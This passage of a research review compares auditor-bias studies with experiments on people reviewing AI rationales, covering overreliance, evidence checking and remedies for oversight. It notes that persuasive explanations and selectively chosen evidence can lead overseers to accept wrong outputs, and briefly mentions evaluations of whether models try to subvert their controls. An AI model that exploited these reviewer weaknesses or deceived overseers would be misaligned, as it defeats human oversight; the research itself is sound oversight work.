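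In the control group, auditors whose firm worried about wasted money found the forecast more reasonable. Accountability didn't reduce this difference. It also didn't make auditors' choice of evidence more balanced, which surprised Zhou because the standards clearly require auditors to consider evidence on both sides.

Zhou had expected accountability to fail at a later step, when auditors interpret the evidence, because the standards require only that they be objective. In Zhou's example, someone who has to justify an answer to "Which artist is more prolific?" can count paintings, but someone who has to justify an answer to "Which artist is better?" can find reasons for whichever one they like. Holding people accountable to a vague standard may therefore make them better at defending their judgments without improving the judgments themselves. The insurer's clause on "sudden" damage is similarly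 open to argument.

The experiment was a fairly mild test of accountability. Every group read the relevant standards just before looking at the evidence, and an assessment by researchers matters much less to an auditor than one by a partner or regulator. Still, more pressure might not help, because an auditor who doesn't notice a bias can't correct it by trying harder. Zhou notes that in earlier research, accountability failed to cure the curse of knowledge, the bias Earley and her co-authors studied.

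### Enjoying the work

The firm's concern had no significant effect on the judgments of auditors who had thought about what they enjoyed in their work, which fits the experiment by Kadous and Zhou described in the last section. When they chose and interpreted evidence, these auditors leaned against the conclusion their firm seemed to want, and this offset a bias toward it that directly affected their final judgment.

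Auditors in the control group searched for and interpreted evidence without bias, but still leaned towards what their firm seemed to want. A reviewer who checked only whether their files covered both sides would have found nothing wrong.

However, the main result depends on Zhou's exclusion of nine auditors who had misdescribed the firm's concern. With them included, the p-value rises from 0.05 to 0.18, well short of statistical significance. The case was also deliberately ambiguous about whether the forecast was reasonable, so the experiment shows that intrinsic motivation reduced a bias, but not that it led to more correct answers.

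### Who hires the auditor

Auditors' strongest incentive to accept management's explanations may be that the client chooses and pays them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that this arrangement biases auditors gradually and usually without their noticing. On this view, most auditors who go along with a client sincerely believe they are being objective, so appeals to their ethics will do little to reduce the bias.

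Moore and his co-authors also criticize the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The law requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, but the firm can stay. It bans audit firms from selling clients many other services, but not tax services. They argue that changes like these improve the appearance of independence more than the reality.

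Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on whom they work for. In their study, 130 auditors from one of the four largest audit firms judged five difficult accounting treatments. Those who imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor approved 29 percent of the treatments, while those who imagined working for an outside investor approved 21 percent.

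The difference was statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of appointment. Working for an investor changes who will use the work as well as who pays for it. The auditors were also unusually wary. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after that firm collapsed, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias." Their wariness may explain why they rejected nearly three-quarters of the treatments, and it makes it more striking that a few words about a hypothetical employer had an effect.

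The experiment also bears on the idea that auditors should form their own estimate before seeing management's. Half of the auditors had to say what the right accounting would be before deciding whether to accept the company's version. This did not significantly change how often they approved it or how much their employer influenced them. An auditor who already leans towards the client can apparently do so in an independent estimate too.

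In further experiments, the researchers paid people who weren't auditors to advocate for a buyer or seller and then to value the same company impartially. Their private valuations still favored the side they had advocated for, even though they earned more for being close to an expert panel's figure. The extra payment in one of these experiments was only $3, but the result fits the idea that people can't simply drop a bias when it costs them money.

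Later evidence is mixed. In the Dutch experiment on disclosure checklists, auditors hired by management were, if anything, slightly stricter than those hired by an audit committee until they completed a checklist. In Kerler's study, auditors didn't respond to the client's financial importance. Zhou cites research in which disclosing a conflict of interest made advisers more biased, perhaps because the warning left them feeling free to give worse advice.

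### Reporting one problem and accepting the next

The same feeling of having done one's duty may explain the licensing effect, in which auditors became more lenient after reporting a weakness in a client's controls. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) describes the two experiments. Auditors judged a furniture maker with $100.8 million of aging inventory. The audit team's calculations supported writing off as much as $75.6 million, while the finance chief wanted to write off only $39.8 million.

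In the first experiment, 89 audit seniors stated the smallest inventory write-off they would accept. Those who had reported no control weakness would let the company keep the inventory on its books at up to $32.0 million, while those who had reported one would accept up to $41.3 million. The second group was more lenient, even though weak controls make errors more likely and should make an auditor stricter. Reporting a weakness in an unrelated account had a similar effect. The auditors didn't seem to be trading one concession for another, because those who had reported a weakness were no more likely to see the inventory question as a negotiation.

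The second experiment repeated the test with 118 managers and partners, and added a prompt. Before starting, some of them listed ways to improve audit quality or reasons why it mattered to them. The table shows the highest inventory value they would accept:

| | No weakness reported | Weakness reported |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | $36.0 million | $47.8 million |
| Audit quality prompt | $47.9 million | $36.0 million |

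Without the prompt, the licensing effect appeared again but was only marginally significant. The prompt removed it among auditors who had reported a weakness. But auditors who had reported none became more lenient after the prompt, by almost the same amount, so the average accepted value across both groups was about $42 million with or without the prompt.

The increase among auditors who had reported no weakness narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be partly due to chance. Bauer and his co-authors suggest that the prompt made auditors act consistently, so those who had found one problem kept finding problems and those who had found none kept finding none. Their proposal to give the prompt only after an auditor has decided to report a weakness is sensible but still needs to be tested.

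### Rules that require consultation

A firm can also require a second opinion rather than leave the decision to the auditor. The Netherlands introduced a rule that auditors must consult a technical expert when they find signs of fraud. *The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment* (Gold, Knechel and Wallage, 2010) reports two experiments with 208 Dutch managers and partners, run while firms were still deciding how strictly to apply the rule. The strict version required auditors to consult the expert and follow the advice, while the lenient version made both optional.

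The case involved a discrepancy in an office furniture company's inventory. The warehouse manager hinted at deliberate manipulation, while the finance chief blamed a new computer system. The auditors gave two probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent:

| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Would consult an expert, experiment 1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| Would consult an expert, experiment 2 | 57.7 | 82.1 |
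| Issue indicates material fraud, experiment 1 | 58.1 | 65.6 |
| Issue indicates material fraud, experiment 2 | 59.8 | 69.0 |

The strict rule made auditors more likely to consult, as its supporters wanted. But it also made them think fraud was more likely, although the rule had no bearing on what had happened in the warehouse. Statistically, the increase in willingness to consult accounted for the increase in suspicion. The researchers think auditors may have raised their estimate of fraud to justify calling in an expert. Hackenbrack and Nelson's auditors did something similar when they interpreted "reasonably estimated" to fit the outcome they wanted.

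The case had no known answer, so the higher estimates weren't necessarily wrong, but across many honest clients they would probably lead to unnecessary work. A deadline of eight days instead of three months led managers to rate fraud as more likely, but partners and senior managers to rate it as less likely. The more senior auditors are responsible for keeping the audit on time, which gives them a reason to hope there is no fraud.

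### How clients react to skeptical auditors

Auditors depend on clients for much of their evidence, so an annoyed client can make an audit harder. Eutsler, Holderness and colleagues (2019), in *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will*, studied this online with 137 office workers who had dealt with external auditors. The participants played a manager at a computer chip company and all received the same seven questions from an auditor. Some were told that the auditor was asking far more questions than auditors had in previous years, and others that he was asking far fewer.

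Participants who thought Joe was unusually skeptical felt more ill will towards him, averaging about 4.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.7 among the others. Since 4.5 is still below the midpoint, they were more irritated than hostile. The study had no version in which Joe asked the usual number of questions, so part of the difference may be because the others were pleased to get a light audit. Participants who felt more ill will were more inclined to recommend changing auditors and gave Joe fewer pieces of evidence.

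A second experiment, with 183 people, confirmed that skepticism increased ill will, but ill will no longer predicted how much evidence participants supplied. The experiment also varied whether the evidence supported the company's accounting. Skepticism caused almost no extra ill will among participants who knew their evidence was weak, presumably because they expected hard questions. A client who stays pleasant under questioning may therefore have weaker evidence than one who gets annoyed.

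In the first experiment, Joe could reduce ill will by complimenting the manager on how well they understood the company. Apologizing or explaining that auditing standards required the questions had no significant effect. But flattery is risky. Koch and Salterio found that auditors proposed smaller corrections when they felt closer to a client, and trying to be liked may make an auditor feel closer to the client too.

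### What inspection changes

Regulatory inspections are meant to counteract these pressures by giving auditors someone other than the client to worry about. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for American audits of listed companies, inspect audit firms and punish failures. There is some evidence that auditors respond. In a survey by Westermann and colleagues, described by Schaefer and Brazel, auditors reported that PCAOB inspections and reviews of their working papers made them more skeptical, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so.

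The survey therefore supports both inspection and the main objection to it. An auditor who expects an inspection may examine the coating's useful life more carefully, or may spend the same hours writing a longer memo to show that someone considered it. An inspector can see the longer memo more easily than the more careful examination. Griffith and her co-authors found a similar problem when auditors told them that inspections reinforced the habit of checking management's estimates piece by piece.

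Auditors' own explanations of what makes them skeptical are weak evidence, because people often misjudge what influences them. The rate at which inspectors find deficient audits is also hard to interpret. Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom tend to choose riskier audits for inspection, so the rate doesn't represent audits in general. A fall in the rate could mean that auditors are doing better work, that they are documenting it better, or that inspectors have chosen different audits. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't done enough to support the opinion, but the accounts may still be right.

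Inspection doesn't seem to have changed how supervisors treat skeptical staff. Brazel and his co-authors ran their replication partly because regulators had pressed firms on skepticism since the original study and firms might have improved their training, but the ratings hardly changed. Schaefer and Brazel suggest that inspectors examine how firms evaluate staff whose extra checks found nothing.

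### How these remedies compare

The table uses the grades from the last section. None of these remedies is graded "repeated", which requires at least two research teams to have found similar benefits. In this table, "doubtful" also covers remedies that failed. Most of the experiments had no known right answer, so researchers couldn't count false alarms.

| Remedy | Has anyone repeated it? | False alarms | Grade |
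|---|---|---|---|
| Explain extra checks in the budget file | No benefit in three studies by one team | Not measured | Doubtful |
| Reward a fruitless check once | Backfired in one team's experiments | Not measured | Doubtful |
| Reward sensible checks consistently | By one team only | Unknown | Single studies |
| Hold auditors accountable for their process | One favorable study, one with no benefit | Unknown | Doubtful |
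| Think about intrinsic motivation | By overlapping teams | Unknown | Single studies |
| Have someone other than management hire the auditor | Results conflict | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Prompt auditors to think about audit quality | No | Not measured, but some auditors became more lenient | Doubtful |
| Require consultation on possible fraud | Twice, by one team | Suspicion rose on identical facts | Doubtful |
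| Inspect audits | Survey evidence only | Unknown | Single studies |

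## What happens when people review AI rationales?

Reviewers usually accept more correct AI outputs when the outputs come with a rationale. But rationales seldom help reviewers catch wrong outputs, and some make them miss more. Reviewers do better when they can quickly check the evidence behind an output. In the study closest to compliance work, law students who reviewed court files with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and made fewer of their own.

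A reviewer's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the insurer's claims system gets 90 of every 100 claims right. A reviewer who approves every decision is right 90 percent of the time but catches no errors. The most useful experiments therefore separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones.

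### Explanations and wrong answers

Overseers can't always work out the right answer independently. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati recreated this situation with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

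| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning trace, the text it produced before answering | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points, but raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four. The reasoning trace did not change acceptance of wrong answers. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of roughly seven points, so chance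 could easily explain any of the differences in the last column. The researchers report no significance tests in the main text.

The paper also measures "false trust," the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It describes explanations as increasing false trust, but the rate was highest when participants saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent, compared with 43.9 percent when they saw the one-sided argument.

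Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They rated 83 percent of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments after the answer was given. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly.

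A larger experiment provides stronger evidence of overreliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5 percent of the time.

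People working alone correctly judged 71.3 percent of the sentences the assistant had got right and 61.5 percent of those it had got wrong. People who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict together correctly judged 86 percent of the sentences it had got right. But they did significantly worse than people working alone on the sentences it had got wrong, so seeing the full output did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

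Overreliance did not increase significantly when people saw only the assistant's verdict. It did when they also saw a confidence score or the assistant's evidence and reasoning, which suggests that this material made wrong verdicts more persuasive. In another condition, people saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Their overreliance disappeared, but so did the benefit when the assistant was right. The researchers think these people may have ignored both arguments.

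### Quotations and sound reasoning

If people judge explanations by how they look, they are more likely to accept a wrong answer that is presented well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On one type of question, a team of players first agreed on an answer. It then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

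The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was correct and whether the players chose it. A language model's ratings of how well an explanation reflected an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was predicted correctness with 76 and 72 percent accuracy, respectively. The players' choices followed more superficial features. The presence of quotations predicted their choices with 70 percent accuracy, similarity in meaning with 66 percent and word overlap with 63 percent.

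These are correlations, so they don't show that adding a quotation would have changed anyone's mind. Looking for quotations can also be sensible. In one round, one AI teammate agreed with the players and reported 95 percent confidence, while the other disagreed with 80 percent confidence. The players switched to the second answer because its explanation cited the question's text, and they were right. Whether an explanation rested on evidence was among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices. But a quotation is useful only if it is genuine and supports the claim, and Verma found that a model checking legal citations sometimes invented quotations.

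Players also put too much weight on agreement. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7 percent of cases overall, but in more than 10 percent when both AI teammates agreed on the wrong answer. When one AI teammate made the same mistake as the team, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time.

### When explanations improve decisions

Explanations can improve people's decisions without helping them spot errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All of them had bought or evaluated used cars, but none was a professional dealer. Each person examined 16 real German listings with advice from GPT-5.1. The advice was right on 75 percent of the listings, based on answers from three automotive experts.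 Half of the participants also saw an explanation.

Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent, a modest but statistically significant improvement on the one-sided test the researchers had planned. They count every correct decision as appropriate reliance, so on their measure explanations helped. The gain came from the listings where the AI was right:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
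|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The small drop in errors caught was not significant. Still, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the share of correct advice, these figures imply that explanations change accuracy by

4.7a − 2.3(1 − a) percentage points.

At 75 percent accuracy, this is a gain of about three points, and the benefit disappears only if the AI is right less than a third of the time. An overseer who cares far more about errors than about correct outputs would need to weigh them differently.

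The experiment also tested a form of openness that did reduce the number of errors caught. The AI had made one assessment of each car from its photographs and another from its specifications, and half of the participants saw these two verdicts as well as the overall advice. They followed correct advice more often than the other participants did (74.7 percent versus 69.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8 percent versus 41.9). The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed.

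All four groups would have made more correct decisions by accepting all of the AI's advice, which was right 75 percent of the time. Their own accuracy ranged from 61.8 to 66.9 percent because they overrode correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice. Reviewers can therefore do harm by being skeptical of advice that is correct.

### Reviewing court judgments requirement by requirement

The experiment most similar to compliance review involved debt collection lawsuits in Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment, a ruling made without hearing the other side. Only 6 percent of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so court staff have to find errors that nobody else will point out. They spend an average of four minutes on each case and have more than a dozen legal requirements to check.

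In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which a court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and tries to collect them. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent needed corrections before a judgment.

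The researchers then built an assistant, based on the model GPT-4.1, that checks seven requirements:

- The plaintiff must not ask for more in the request for judgment than in the original complaint.
- The file must include a contract or statement showing that the defendant agreed to the debt.
- Someone with knowledge of the records must have signed a sworn declaration.
- Evidence must support the balance the plaintiff claims.
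- Evidence must support the date of the last payment, and the plaintiff must have sued within four years of it.
- Evidence must support the debtor's last known address.
- Evidence must support the chain of companies that have owned the debt.

Each requirement consists of smaller questions. For the date of the last payment, a reviewer decides whether the complaint states a date, whether a sworn declaration supports it, and whether the plaintiff sued in time. The case fails the requirement if any answer is "no."

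For each question, the assistant marks the requirement as satisfied or not satisfied, gives a short explanation and quotes its evidence. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted before recording a decision. The software extracts quotations and confirms that they appear in the file before it writes the explanation. This prevents the assistant from inventing a quotation, but it could still choose a real one that doesn't support its conclusion.

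In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training based on the court's standard procedure. Each then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. One group had the assistant, and another answered the same questions from the case files alone. The researchers analyzed 204 case reviews from each group and compared them with the majority decision of three trained annotators.

The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26 percent faster. This table separates the defects they caught from the valid cases they wrongly rejected:

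| Type of defect | Number of defects | Caught, no assistant | Caught, with assistant | Valid cases rejected, no assistant | Valid cases rejected, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent a judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Needs correction | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

The increase from 73 to 82 percent amounts to one extra case because there were so few defects. Catching 17 inflated amounts instead of 11 is more impressive, but the clearest benefit was fewer false alarms. On the last-payment requirement, for example, the published rates imply that students without the assistant wrongly rejected about 42 of 172 valid cases, while students with it wrongly rejected about 23.

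The table divides cases by whether they were defective, not by whether the assistant was right. When the assistant was wrong, students who used it caught most of its mistakes. But students working alone tended to get slightly more of those cases right, so there was some overreliance. When the assistant was right, students who used it generally followed it, including on cases that unaided students got wrong. This gain outweighed the loss from overreliance.

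The assistant alone was right on 87 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the requirement. Students using it scored slightly higher than the assistant on six of the seven requirements and lower on one, though these differences were not statistically significant. The differences and the mistakes the students caught suggest that the students were doing more than approving the assistant's recommendations.

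The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for a particular fact. It cut errors by 62 percent on the claimed balance and by about half on the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. On the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, the improvements in speed and accuracy were not significant. Earlier research described in *AI Watchdog* (2026) may explain the difference. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task without help. A highlighted payment date takes seconds to check, but checking the solution to a physics problem may take as much work as solving it.

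The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales, because the results include no comparison with students who saw the assistant's verdicts without its explanations and quotations. Both groups also worked through an explicit list of requirements, which isn't standard practice at the court. Every item on that list mattered to the decision, unlike those on the disclosure checklists that made Dutch auditors more lenient. The students had more time than court staff and were much more willing to reject a case. The court had rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

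A four-hour session can't establish how reviewers would behave after months of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

### Where reviewers look

A rationale can draw attention away from what it describes. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record where 16 nurses and shift planners looked as they reviewed suggested changes to a hospital schedule. Each person reviewed six suggestions with brief explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing," and six without.

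With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 percent, and the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2 to 63.5 percent. Some of this shift is unsurprising, because explanations take time to read. The researchers suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the schedule. The explanations may also have replaced checks that people still needed to make, since a planner can't tell from a phrase like "reduction of overstaffing" whether the change leaves the night shift without an experienced nurse.

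Participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions whether or not they saw explanations, and the explanations didn't make them more confident. The study did not compare good suggestions with bad ones, so it can't establish whether the shift in attention caused anyone to miss an error.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. An AI system judged eight claims as true or false, and participants could click to read the two documents behind each judgment. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 57 percent of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55 percent of those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

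Reading fewer documents did not lead to measurably worse decisions:

| What participants saw | Used the verdict when the AI was right | Used the verdict when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between explanations were not significant. Participants may have been cautious partly because asking for more research had no downside for them, which is rarely true for an overseer with a queue of cases.

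Easy access to the evidence probably helped too. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. Warren and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in which people clicked on an AI's external sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. People in that experiment still overrelied on the AI less when it listed sources, so they may have been responding more to the sources' presence or reputation than to their contents. In the fact-checking experiment, where the documents didn't name their sources, some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability.

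People who trusted the system less relied more on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29), while those who trusted it more relied more on its explanations. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." But the researchers measured trust at the end, so other participants may have come to distrust the system only after checking its claims.

Distrust helps only when something is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people who used a chatbot to search for information. More trusting users were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong and more accurate when it was right. Distrusting every output therefore leads to more false alarms, as presumptive doubt does in auditing.

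### Devices for reducing overreliance

One way researchers have tried to make reviewers think for themselves is to show them the evidence without the AI's conclusion. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, some people saw only search results and selected quotations. Compared with people working alone, they did better on the sentences the assistant had got right and no worse on those it had got wrong. None of the other nine conditions produced both results.

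Another approach is to show people more than one answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. On questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, but the significant gain was on questions the model had answered correctly. People tended to settle on the first answer, even when the second was right.

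The table compares these devices with working alone, except for arguments on both sides, which it compares with seeing the AI's answer and no explanation. When people didn't see the AI's verdict, "errors caught" means they answered correctly where the AI had been wrong, and "correct outputs rejected" means they answered incorrectly where the AI had been right.

| Device | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
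|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain) | 64.0%, compared with 61.5%; not significant | 20.7%, compared with 28.7% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts (Jain) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Arguments for and against one answer (Palod) | 53.1%, compared with 45.8%; no significance test | 32.3%, compared with 39.6%; no significance test |
| The AI's two likeliest answers (Xu) | Accuracy rose 5.3 points; not significant | Accuracy rose 17.4 points |
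| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Results conflict | Unclear |

None of the devices in this table that were tested in a direct comparison produced a statistically significant increase in errors caught. Arguments for and against had the largest apparent effect, but that experiment was small. Evidence without a verdict has the best support, mainly because it helped people accept correct outputs without making them worse at catching errors. But the AI still chooses the evidence, so the insurer's system could show an overseer several genuine documents and leave out the plumber's report.

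The benefit of evidence may also depend on the reviewers' skill. Jain and colleagues ran another round with the same pool of people after they had had more practice. Accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent across all the sentences. On the sentences where the assistant was unsure, evidence alone no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate than working alone.

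Cognitive forcing techniques interrupt people's automatic acceptance of an AI's answer. One such technique asks reviewers to give their own answer before they see the AI's, much like asking auditors to form an expectation before they see management's figure. *AI Watchdog* reports that in experiments on single decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, three such techniques failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. They worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

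The teams in the trivia tournament also answered first, and their accuracy rose from 42.8 percent to 81.7 percent after they saw the AI answers. They would have scored 77.6 percent by always picking the better of their two AI teammates' answers. Because every team answered first, the tournament can't show whether that step helped. But it did show when teams changed their minds, which would help an organization measure overreliance.

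Forcing techniques also take time and can annoy the people who have to use them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the versions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. An overseer who has to write an answer for each of 200 routine claims may soon write whatever is quickest.

Dividing a decision into parts can focus reviewers' attention, as it did in the court experiment, but the parts have to cover the question being asked. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller tasks and gave people the tasks it was least confident about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts. It made no difference when people had to detect whether an AI was being deceptive, because the model divided up the topic of the conversation rather than the question of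 deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, people might check the gardening advice and never consider whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

An organization can also save human review for the cases where the AI is least sure. Jain and colleagues let their AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and combined several people's ratings on the rest. When reviewers had evidence to help them, people and AI together reached 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. Xu and colleagues tried a similar approach without assistance for reviewers, and accuracy rose only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. Their model was often just as confident when it was wrong, and those confident mistakes would never reach a reviewer. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying errors.

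### Rationales that cite a policy

Of these experiments, only the court study had people decide whether a case met written legal requirements. In most of the others, people judged whether an answer, a claim or a price was right. The nurse scheduling system checked working-time rules, but the explanations in that experiment were about staffing levels.

Even the court study mostly tested rules that a reviewer can check by looking at the page, such as whether a complaint states a payment date. Two people who look carefully will usually agree. Deciding whether water damage was "sudden" requires more interpretation, and that is where the insurer's system went wrong on the rotten floor.

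*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) presents the design of an experiment in which people report illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act, with help from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. The researchers assess whether people identify the right legal provision and how well they justify their reports. These measures would reveal cases in which someone correctly reports a post but, following the AI, cites the wrong law.

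## Which lessons carry over to AI oversight?

The audit remedies most likely to help in AI oversight are those that make reviewers check the evidence. Remedies that only make reviewers more suspicious are a poor fit, because most AI outputs are right and suspicious reviewers will reject some correct ones. Unlike auditors, overseers can also change one fact in a case and have the system decide it again.

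### How the two settings differ

Unlike an executive whose bonus depends on an overvalued patent, the insurer's claims system gains nothing from paying for a rotten floor, and it probably didn't leave out the plumber's report to fool anyone. The audit research on managers' excuses and auditors' loyalty to clients therefore applies only loosely to AI review. But other people's interests can shape a rationale. The customer wants the money and supplies part of the file, and the insurer may have adjusted the system to settle claims quickly. Overseers also can't rule out deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which OpenAI brought in outside evaluators to find out whether its models try to subvert the controls on them.

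Overseers often have better access to the evidence than auditors do. An auditor depends on management's staff for much of it, while the insurer's overseer can open the same plumber's report the AI system used. This advantage shrinks when an AI agent gathers the evidence itself, for example by phoning the plumber and summarizing the call.

Court staff have much less time per case than auditors, though. In Los Angeles, they spend about four minutes on a default judgment, while an auditor may spend days on a patent. Adding ten minutes to each review would hardly matter to the auditor but would more than triple the court's workload.

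Both kinds of reviewer get poor feedback on their mistakes. A company may take years to write down an overvalued patent, and a customer who receives money she wasn't owed won't appeal. The insurer can create feedback by mixing claims with known answers into the queue and counting how many errors its overseers catch. An audit firm would find that much harder to do with a real client.

The overseer may be less independent than an auditor, who works for a separate firm. Overseers often work for the company that chose the system and wants its claims settled. A second AI system isn't necessarily independent of the first, since both may miss the same errors.

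The insurer's biggest advantage over an auditor is that it can submit the same claim to the AI as often as it likes, each time in a fresh session with one fact changed. An auditor can't ask management to forecast the patent's sales again as if it didn't know about the bonus.

### Which remedies transfer

The table shows, for each remedy, whether its mechanism exists in AI review, what evidence there is from AI review, and what its downsides are. "None found" means none of the experiments in the last section tested the remedy, though others may have.

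| Remedy | Does the mechanism exist? | Evidence from AI review | Main cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each requirement at its source | Yes | Good results in the court study, but both groups had the list | Writing a list for each rule | Use widely |
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Yes | Conflicting | A full decision on every case | Use on costly cases |
| Record evidence for and against | Yes | None found | A few minutes per case | Use on costly cases |
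| Write a counterexplanation | Yes | Uncertain results from showing people AI-written arguments on both sides | A few minutes, and doubts about right outputs | Use on costly cases |
| Add a second reviewer | Only if the reviewer opens the evidence | None found | Up to twice the time | Use on costly cases |
| Learn a warning sign | Yes, but the signs differ | None found | Studying each system's errors | Develop new signs |
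| Presume doubt | Yes | Distrust helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right | Many false alarms | Avoid |
| Prompt a mindset or intrinsic motivation | Probably | None found | Little time | Unproven |
| Reward sensible checks consistently | Yes | None found | Supervisors' time | Worth testing |
| Hold reviewers accountable for their process | Yes | None found | Paperwork | Unproven |
| Require consultation | Yes | None found | Experts' time, and perhaps more suspicion | Limit to defined triggers |
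| Explain fruitless checks, reward one of them, or prompt thoughts of quality | Yes | None found | Small | Avoid, given the audit results |
| Appoint reviewers independently and inspect their work | Yes | None found | Outside staff and access | Worth testing |

Some of these conclusions rest mainly on the audit evidence. Recording the evidence on both sides improved auditors' handling of a biased estimate, and the method doesn't depend on a manager's motives, so it should transfer. Rewarding sensible checks that find nothing should also transfer, since an insurer's supervisor can easily mistake them for wasted time. The cue about vocal discomfort doesn't transfer to written text. An overseer would have to learn which mistakes a particular system tends to make, such as citing the right clause but overlooking its exclusions, and might have to relearn them when the developer updates the system.

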